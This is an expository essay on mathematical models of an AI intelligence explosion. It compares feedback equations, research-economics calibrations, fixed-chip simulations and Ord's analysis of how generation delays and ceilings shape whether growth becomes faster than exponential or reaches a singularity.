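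Yudkowsky makes a subtler argument from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with fewer neurons. If extra thinking had little value, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain would evolve to be smaller and use less energy. Brains instead grew over the course of human evolution, so better "algorithms" must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns over that range, but Yudkowsky concedes that we can infer very little from it about the size of the returns.

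He raises several other problems himself. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which would hide any rise in the difficulty of improving brains. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to study its fossils, so Earth's record may be unusually favourable. The tasks that are hard for evolution may differ from those that are hard for an engineer. The evidence is also limited because evolution improved those brains from outside, so the record contains no case of a mind redesigning itself.

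Whether chess suggests a fizzle depends on how playing strength is measured. Giving an unchanged program exponentially more computing power lets it look ahead a linearly growing number of moves, which seems to raise its Elo rating linearly and so looks like the fizzle. But Elo ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the odds themselves rise as a power of the computing used.

Even a strong system can leave a lot of room for better software. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a chess rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. It was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power, which implies odds of roughly 18 to 1 in its favour. This comparison doesn't measure returns on reinvestment, because people wrote both programs and playing better chess did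 not help them write the next one.

Yudkowsky's list of evidence includes cases that count against his argument. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law of returns covers all these cases, and that somebody needs to build a causal model that fits them all.

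### Bostrom's formula

The formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a place for rising difficulty. It goes in the denominator:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Here I is the system's intelligence, and optimization power has Bostrom's meaning of research effort, not Yudkowsky's bits.

Time is measured from crossover, when the system contributes as much effort as the people do. The system's intelligence, I, and both efforts are set to 1 at that point. If human effort stays fixed and the system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, total effort is 1 + I.

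If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence (I) grows at a rate proportional to 1 + I, where 1 is the human contribution, so 1 + I doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every 18 months, intelligence that starts at 1 reaches 3 after 18 months, 7 after 36 and 15 after 54. As the human share becomes negligible, the growth of intelligence approaches an ordinary exponential.

If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I, growth starts at the same speed as before, but its speed is now proportional to I(1 + I). Intelligence reaches 2.4 after nine months, 8.2 after 15 and about 25 after 17. It becomes infinite after 18 months, as it does on the curve in Bostrom's book.

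Falling recalcitrance is a less extravagant assumption than it may sound, because it follows from supposing that constant human effort was already doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months before crossover. Solomonoff likewise supposes that constant effort doubles computing power per dollar every four years, and Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption about chip speed. All three then feed the improvement back into the effort, which makes the growth rate proportional to the square of the quantity being improved.

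### From a closed loop to faster-than-exponential growth

The pattern is general. If research effort rises in proportion to A, closing the loop adds one to the power p in the feedback equation. Where that leaves p depends on what a constant effort would have achieved:

| Growth of A under constant effort | p before | p after | Growth once the loop closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | Singularity |
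| Equal gains each year | 0 | 1 | Exponential |
| Shrinking gains, as the square root of time | −1 | 0 | Equal gains each year |

In every row, progress eventually becomes faster than it was before the loop closed, but only in the first row does it become faster than exponential. An argument for faster-than-exponential growth must therefore assume not just that the loop closes, but also that the yearly gains in A get larger under constant effort.

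Growth also need not divide as sharply into dying out and running away as Yudkowsky's 2008 argument suggests. *Why AI may not foom* points out that he speaks of folding a "whole chain of differential equations", but the passage leading up to that claim contains only one. It is the equation for compound interest, whose solution grows exponentially for ever at whatever rate one chooses. Growth curves with p just below and just above 1 can also look much alike for a long time. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 14 years with p at 0.9, ten years with p at 1 and seven and a half with p at 1.1. The last curve ends in a singularity, but not until almost year 15.

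Yudkowsky grants much of this. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion* he says that a folded curve need not turn sharply upwards, and that with sublinear returns it will be slower than the original. (His own equation gives faster growth than that. If chip speed rose as the square root of research time, folding would make it rise in a straight line.) In the 2013 report he treats the size of the returns as an open problem and says he can make only qualitative predictions.

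He does argue that the returns are high enough. He says any difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have improved chips exponentially. This would follow if the engineers' effort had stayed constant, but he reports in the same paper that Intel's research hours and spending also grew exponentially.

Suppose research effort had doubled every three years and chip speed every two. Each doubling of speed would have taken about 1.6 times as much research as the one before. If the researchers then become software running on those chips, each doubling of speed also doubles their effort. That is more than the 1.6-fold increase needed, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. If effort had instead doubled every two years and speed every three, each doubling of speed would have taken about 2.8 times as much research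 as the one before. Doubling the effort would not be enough to keep up, and with the researchers running on the chips, each doubling would take about 40% longer than the last.

Human engineers would have seen exponential progress in both histories. Yudkowsky says that Intel's history resembles the first, because computing power doubled faster than the investment behind it. But much of that investment went into factories, which faster thinking replaces less easily than it replaces engineers. How fast AI software improves relative to the investment in it has to be measured.

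## The case from the economics of research

Economists have long studied how much progress a given amount of research produces, and their models allow for ideas becoming harder to find. The recent case for a singularity is based on one of these models, with AI in place of the human researchers. It needs a much weaker assumption than Solomonoff's or Yudkowsky's, because it doesn't require constant research effort to produce exponential growth.

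### Research labour and rising difficulty

The model comes from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where E is the research labour at work and c is a constant. Lambda is how strongly progress responds to more labour at one time. If lambda is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is one half, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Beta is how fast further ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

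$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{c\,E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Each doubling of labour multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β. If β is zero, a constant research staff would produce exponential growth, as Solomonoff assumed. If β is one, that staff would add the same amount to A each year.

When β is above zero, a steady growth rate requires more and more labour. If labour grows exponentially, A eventually doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour. This ratio is r, the returns to research. The usual definition counts all the research done so far instead of the current labour, but under exponential growth the two double equally often. In the two histories of chip design described earlier, r was 1.5 in the one where speed doubled faster than effort and two thirds in the one where it doubled more slowly.

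With human researchers, neither value leads to runaway growth. The workforce grows because of outside factors such as population and budgets, and A settles into exponential growth at r times the workforce's growth rate. Eth and Davidson note in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this kind of model can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Many rival models can't easily explain this.

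### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now let AI systems do all the research. C is the computing power available to run them, and A is the amount of research work that each unit of computing power yields. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is therefore C times A, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = c\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

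With the number of chips fixed, this is the feedback equation again, with power p = 1 + λ − β. Under constant effort the power was 1 − β, so closing the loop adds λ. Growth ends in a singularity when p > 1, that is, when λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If r is above one, the larger workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly one, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last.

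The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. For example, r can be 2 in two cases where the first doubling takes a year. If lambda is 1 and beta is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about three and a half years. If lambda is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and together they take about 15 years.

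### The calibration of September 2026

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) applied this model to the automation of AI research. They argue that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

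*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of the same equation, reports Chan and colleagues' central estimates as 1.40 for lambda and 1.01 for beta. That makes r about 1.39. The power p is 1 + 1.40 − 1.01, which is also 1.39, but r and p are different quantities and are nearly equal here only because beta is close to one.

Li and colleagues start the curve at the growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Growth speeds up from the start, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, and the curve reaches the singularity, where it becomes vertical, after about 16.7 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months instead, the singularity would come after 19 months. In both versions, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before.

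The growth rate on this curve depends only on how much of the time to the singularity is left. It has doubled when half the time remains and is ten times its starting value when a tenth remains:

| Month | Growth rate (start = 1) | Doubling time at that rate | A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 8.3 | 2 | 2.3 months | 6 |
| 12.5 | 4 | 1.1 months | 35 |
| 15 | 10 | 2 weeks | about 370 |
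| 16.5 | 100 | 33 hours | about 130,000 |

Chan and colleagues add up only nine doublings, the first of which takes 4.5 months. Together the nine take about 17 months, after which progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes their most quoted estimate, which fits this result. If nothing holds the process back, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's research would take about five weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they also call an intelligence explosion far from certain.

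A lambda of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect lambda to be one or less, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way. If lambda were one and beta stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, and growth would be almost exactly exponential, with no singularity.

Changing lambda alone may be too harsh a test, though. When research labour and software have both grown exponentially, their growth rates determine the ratio r but not lambda and beta separately. If r stays at 1.39 and lambda is one, beta must be about 0.72. The singularity then still occurs, but at about month 23 instead of month 16.7.

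Real improvements don't arrive smoothly, so Li and colleagues also analyse a version in which they come at random, at a rate that rises with A. The process is still certain to explode if r is above one and still never explodes if r is one or less, but the date becomes very uncertain. If every improvement doubles A and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the singularity comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months.

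This range stays the same fraction of the time left as the singularity approaches, even for an observer who watches the process and knows all the parameters. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity would have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. This calibration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for that 95% chance. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts.

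Uncertainty about the parameters widens the range further. If lambda could be barely above beta, the average wait for a singularity is infinite, even when a singularity is certain, because the wait is extremely long in the cases closest to the threshold.

### An explosion on a fixed number of chips

Eth and Davidson make the fullest argument that an intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed number of chips. Better chips take a long time to design and manufacture, as sceptics often point out, but better software can run on the chips a company already has. Eth and Davidson therefore ask what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research. The supply would probably keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely.

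Eth and Davidson's argument begins with a sudden increase in the number of researchers. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025 they estimated that the chips needed to train such a model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. The first systems able to replace researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, but efficiency gains would soon reduce that amount. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and they guess that the AI researchers could shorten this to a month or two.

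Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r. They illustrate this with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and papers make the software more efficient. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. In the other, it takes one and a half times as many:

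| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both versions. When the number of papers triples, r is about 0.63 and progress slows. When it rises by half, r is about 1.7 and the curve becomes vertical after eight months. The dividing line between these outcomes is a doubling in the number of papers, because the doubled workforce exactly offsets it.

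Software could improve quickly even in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the current yearly gain from chips and software combined, but it would start from systems that can already do AI research. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the curve becomes vertical in under three months.

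The value of r must eventually fall to zero, because there is some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent species possible. Training the first AI systems to replace researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

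They estimate that r is between about 1 and 4, based on past rates of software progress and growth in research effort. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because researchers have had more computing power for experiments every year. The threshold of one is well inside this second range. They expect the time needed to train new models to delay an explosion but not prevent it. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" under these conditions, but they are not confident either way.

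### Efficiency and intelligence

In the toy model, efficiency gains let more AI researchers run on the same chips but don't make any of them more intelligent. A singularity in this model is therefore a singularity in efficiency, and infinitely many copies of a mediocre researcher would not be equivalent to one infinitely intelligent researcher.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson also count improvements in what AI can do. They treat such an improvement as one doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling efficiency would. This puts both kinds of progress on one scale, but it assumes that more copies can make up for a missing ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models them separately. In that model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI systems to become capable of more research tasks and to do the tasks they have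 already taken over more efficiently. Both must improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how much progress there would be before software reached its limits. Their simulation separates cognitive labour, L, from the computing power used for experiments, C. The number of chips is fixed, so C is constant while L rises in proportion to the level of software. Total research input is

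$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

If research labour grows but experiments don't, research input is proportional to labour raised to the power α, where α is between zero and one. Doubling the labour then multiplies research input by only 2^α. Each doubling of software now takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if λα/β is above one. Davidson and Houlden use r for this smaller ratio, so an r of 1.2 in their paper is not directly comparable with an r of 1.39 in the calibration above.

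They then add a ceiling. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. If r starts at 1.2, progress begins to slow well before the ceiling, because r falls to one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

The simulation starts when a company's AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. It draws its main parameters at random from these ranges:

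| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before the ceiling | a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold | not stated |

The median speed-up comes from surveys of researchers, a simple economic model and estimates of what AI researchers could do better. In one survey, five researchers guessed how much faster overall AI progress would become. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, this corresponds to a speed-up of about 10 times for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times for software. The ceiling has the weakest support. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training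 could become about ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning, and they acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork about how much further it could go.

Replacing each person with 30 researchers at 30 times the speed gives 900 times as much cognitive labour. If that makes progress eight times as fast, progress rises roughly as labour to the power 0.3. The power is 1.40 in the calibration of Chan and colleagues. If the power stays at 0.3 for later increases in labour, and r is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3.5% less time than the last, compared with 24% less in that calibration. The two papers therefore describe very different accelerations, although both have an r above one. In a typical run of the simulation, most of the speed comes from the initial jump.

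The simulation gives these odds for how much progress would fit into a short time:

| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Three years of AI progress" here includes gains from both additional chips and better software. Since the chips are fixed, matching it through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, it took about three years to go from the language model GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would need either a ceiling far higher than they consider likely or a completely new approach to AI.

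They also try to translate these gains into numbers of researchers, using a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress is about a millionfold increase in effective compute, which might turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed and far more capable than the best human experts.

A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence, noting that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. Davidson and Houlden largely agree. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The odds summarize their beliefs about r, the initial speed-up and the ceiling, so someone with different beliefs would get different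 odds from the same simulation.

### How far the curve can go before the model fails

Software cannot become infinitely good on a finite number of chips, and Chan and colleagues do not predict that it will. According to Li and colleagues, Chan's group treats the vertical part of the curve as a sign that the equation no longer applies, and expects physical limits to push r below one eventually.

The main estimate doesn't require A to become infinite. Progress becomes ten times as fast once A has risen about 370-fold, which takes eight or nine doublings. The equation has to hold only that far, so a limit on A a trillion times higher wouldn't prevent this speedup.

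However, a distant ceiling can matter much earlier if r falls on the way to it. Under Chan and colleagues' calibration and the ceiling rule that Davidson and Houlden use, progress peaks at a little over two and a half times its starting speed if software can improve a millionfold in total, and at only about ten and a half times if it can improve by a factor of ten quadrillion. Davidson and Houlden warn that their rule could make r fall too quickly or too slowly. If r instead stayed near 1.39 until software was close to the ceiling, the tenfold speed-up would come on schedule in both cases. The estimate therefore depends on how r changes over the first eight or nine doublings, when AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed. Nobody has yet observed those conditions.

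The equation also leaves out any delay between creating improved software and using it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a singularity is harder to reach than such economic models imply, because each round of self-improvement takes time, and that time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

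## The case for acceleration without a vertical asymptote

In the feedback equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that this is only a result of the equation's form, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. He thinks this is the more likely outcome if AI progress does become faster than exponential.

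### Adding up the time to infinity

Ord replaces the power of A with any function f(A) that stays above zero:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

At level A, a small further rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every level from the starting point to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\,dA$$

A reaches infinity on that date if the total is finite, but never gets there if the total is infinite, however fast it grows. Jafari and colleagues use the same test, called the Osgood criterion. In the feedback equation, the total is finite whenever p is above one.

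Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. But the growth rate rises too slowly for a singularity. The table compares three cases that all start at A = 2 and take 12 months over the first doubling:

| Growth rate of A | First four doublings (months) | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no limit |
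| Proportional to log A | 12, 7, 5, 3.9 | no limit |
| Proportional to (log A)² | 12, 4, 2, 1.2 | 24 months |

The middle row is the double exponential curve from the earlier plots. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum has no upper limit. Squaring the logarithm makes the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came across this boundary in the 1990s while modelling computers that produce the knowledge needed to build better computers. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), growth was exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, and reached a singularity if it rose with the square of knowledge. He couldn't solve the cases in between, and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast for any computer to calculate. But *SIMPLER Equations for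 Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that a growth rate of A(1 + log A) gives only a double exponential, while squaring the logarithmic factor gives a singularity.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil suggests a reason why progress would depend on a logarithm. He argues that a network's value to each of its n users is proportional to log n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. If knowledge builds on itself in the same way, it grows as a double exponential. The engineer Bob Metcalfe had put the value of a network at n squared, which would make knowledge infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil thinks that figure is too high, and he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge from finite matter and energy.

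As evidence, Kurzweil reports that the doubling time of computing power fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one by 2005. This trend supports the double exponential only weakly, because he also derives the same curve without any network effect, from exponential growth in the money and other resources people put into computing.

Ord gives a version for AI in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from each other. He admits that a slight rise in the difficulty of research would be enough to prevent this kind of growth, and he would consider it barely worth mentioning if progress were continuous.

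### Improvement in separate rounds

AI systems improve in steps, because a developer has to finish an improved system and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the feedback well enough, but a step in AI development can take months.

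If the generation time, the length of one round, never changes, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date and there is no singularity, however large the gain per round.

For example, suppose each round takes three months and adds A squared to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and to about 3.3 million three months later. This growth is double exponential, whereas the continuous version of the rule, with the same starting speed, reaches infinity after only three months. When the generation time is fixed, growth is faster than exponential without a singularity whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to A, so it no longer requires a special function such as A log A.

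A singularity is still possible if the rounds get shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and ΔAₙ the amount that the round adds to A. Ord proves that

$$A(t) \text{ has a singularity} \iff \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite and } \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first requirement is that the generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Otherwise, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. The second requirement is that the gains add up without limit, because otherwise A would stay below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. When both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level by then.

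The software engineers in Yudkowsky's 2008 model meet both conditions, because each of their rounds doubles chip speed and takes half as long as the last. Even a gain of 1 per round, or a gain that shrinks slowly from round to round, is enough if the generation times have a finite total. Larger gains and shorter generation times both make growth steeper, but growth can only become vertical if the generation times shrink towards zero.

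An extra-large gain per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord shows this with two extreme cases, here with a first round of one month:

- Round n takes 1/n months, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in a little over two months. There is no singularity, because the generation times have no finite total.
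- Round n takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds a mere 1/n to A. This curve does have a singularity, after about 100 months. With one month left, A has risen by only about 461.

The case without a singularity is far faster than the case with one for more than eight years. The boundary for generation times has the same form as the one in Moravec's equations. Generation times that shrink as 1/(n log n) shrink too slowly for a singularity, but those that shrink as 1/(n (log n)²) produce one.

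### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

The economic models describe acceleration by the doubling time. Ord defines the doubling time in round n as

$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2 (A_n / A_{n-1})}$$

The doubling time is the length of a round divided by the number of doublings in it. A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. The doubling time therefore can't show whether a developer has shortened the rounds or got more out of each one.

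Suppose A starts at 2 and squares itself in every three-month round. The first round contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, three weeks and then 11 days. In the twentieth round, which ends five years after the start, it is 15 seconds. Each round still takes three months, and A is extremely large but finite. The sum of the doubling times is infinite, because every round adds three months to it.

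In month 15 of the calibrated curve that Chan and colleagues used, software doubles about every two weeks. If a new generation of AI researchers took three months to arrive, each generation would have to be about a hundred times as good as the one before to keep up that pace. Otherwise, new generations would have to arrive more often.

### What a fixed delay does to the economic model

Li and colleagues put a delay directly into the economic equation. Suppose improved software takes a time D to reach the AI workforce, for instance because a training run has to finish first. The research labour at time t then depends on the software of time t − D, while the difficulty of further progress depends on the software already discovered:

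$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big(k\,A(t-D)\big)^{\lambda}$$

Here k converts the level of software into research labour. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay of D months, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. This is because the AI workforce over the next D months consists of software that already exists, so it is finite and can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of each later period of D months.

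If the returns to research, r, are above one, growth approaches a double exponential in which the logarithm of A multiplies by r every D months. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain takes about 6.4 months, and so does going from a millionfold to a trillionfold gain.

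The delay also slows progress well before the singularity would have come. Suppose software is already doubling every 4.5 months when the curve starts. Chan and colleagues' curve becomes vertical after 16.7 months, but with a three-month delay, software is only about 50 times its starting level by then. Progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast, instead of 15 months.

The proof applies only if the delay stays fixed and all the AI labour passes through it. If some improvements reached the workforce immediately, for example through better prompts, the theorem would not apply. Ord shows that an equation with a delay can still have a singularity if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

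### How far the loop can shrink

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the delay need not stay fixed. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, and developers released new frontier models one to two years apart. A developer who makes training twice as efficient can use the gain to train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. If developers regularly use part of their gains to shorten training, the delay keeps shrinking.

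Davidson's median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which is needed to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two and slows acceleration much more.

That estimate assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which the first AI able to do all AI research comes out of a 100-day training run. With one set of parameters, software in the model went to infinity after about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the first run took 30 days instead, the time with retraining fell to ten months. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs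 already take a month or less when it starts, or developers find large gains that don't need retraining. He calls these conclusions tentative, and they depend on training being easy to split across more chips.

Davidson's model is compatible with Ord's theorem, because its training runs shrink fast enough to meet the Zeno condition. The two differ over how long the runs can keep shrinking. A 90-day run halved ten times takes about two hours, and halved 20 times it takes about seven seconds. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and Davidson doesn't claim they can. It is more useful to ask how many halvings are realistic. Making the loop ten times as fast would cut a 90-day run to nine days, and that requires far less than a singularity does.

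AI development also contains several loops of very different lengths. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate improvements in software, in chip technology and in chip production. Ord gives examples of how long such loops take:

- An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and organises its work, in seconds.
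- Designing better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months.
- Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades.

Ord doubts that the fastest loop will set the overall pace, because each fast loop improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some improvements, but it will probably soon run out if the model inside stays the same. Further progress then depends on a slower loop. This is plausible, but it is Ord's judgement, and he doesn't measure how much the fast loops can achieve on their own.

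### From human speed to a plateau

If the generation time has a floor, growth at that floor depends on the gain per generation. A fixed amount gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. Ord finds the fixed percentage quite plausible and describes an intelligence explosion with four phases. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

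Suppose each round raises A by 10%. People need 13 weeks for a round. In the second phase each round takes 10% less time than the last, until a round takes one week:

| Phase | Length of a round | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 13 weeks | 6 years |
| Acceleration | 13 weeks, falling to 1 | 2.3 years |
| Machine speed | 1 week | 24 weeks |
| Plateau | 1 week | longer and longer, until no tenfold gain is left |

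If the rounds in this example could keep shrinking, the curve would become vertical 130 weeks after the acceleration began. With the one-week floor, A has reached only about 26 times its starting level by that week. The two curves are practically identical for the first 119 weeks, so an outside observer could not tell during that time which one they were seeing.

The curve grows faster than exponentially only during the second phase, so it doesn't meet the strict definition, which concerns the long run. For a double exponential to last, the percentage gain would have to keep increasing from round to round. Ord's theorem shows what rules out a singularity, but it doesn't show that gains per round will grow, or even hold steady, as research gets harder.

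The ceiling could lie at very different heights. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game with unfair rules, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Resources set a lower ceiling, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, such as skills that nobody has put into words. Progress could also stall before any of these limits because of a flaw in the AI that started the process, or because the system becomes too complex to keep improving.

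Ord points out that people often picture an intelligence explosion ending in near-omniscience. If a lower ceiling stops it, the resulting system could be much less capable, and explosions that start from different systems could end at different levels of capability.

Other limits apply to the speed of progress rather than its final level. Jafari and colleagues use a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth to derive upper bounds on how fast an AI system can improve. If A would take infinitely long to reach infinity even at the maximum rate, a singularity is ruled out, although A may have no ceiling. They propose that operators deliberately cap power to prevent a singularity.

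### What difference it makes in practice

Ruling out a singularity does little to make AI progress manageable. On the curves plotted earlier, the double exponential was ahead of the singular one for most of the four years. Even a single tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade's progress each year at the old pace. A company three months ahead of its rival would then have a lead that used to take two and a half years of work.

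Ord worries that AI capabilities would outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. In an interview by Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He thinks the possible speed-ups alone make self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI.

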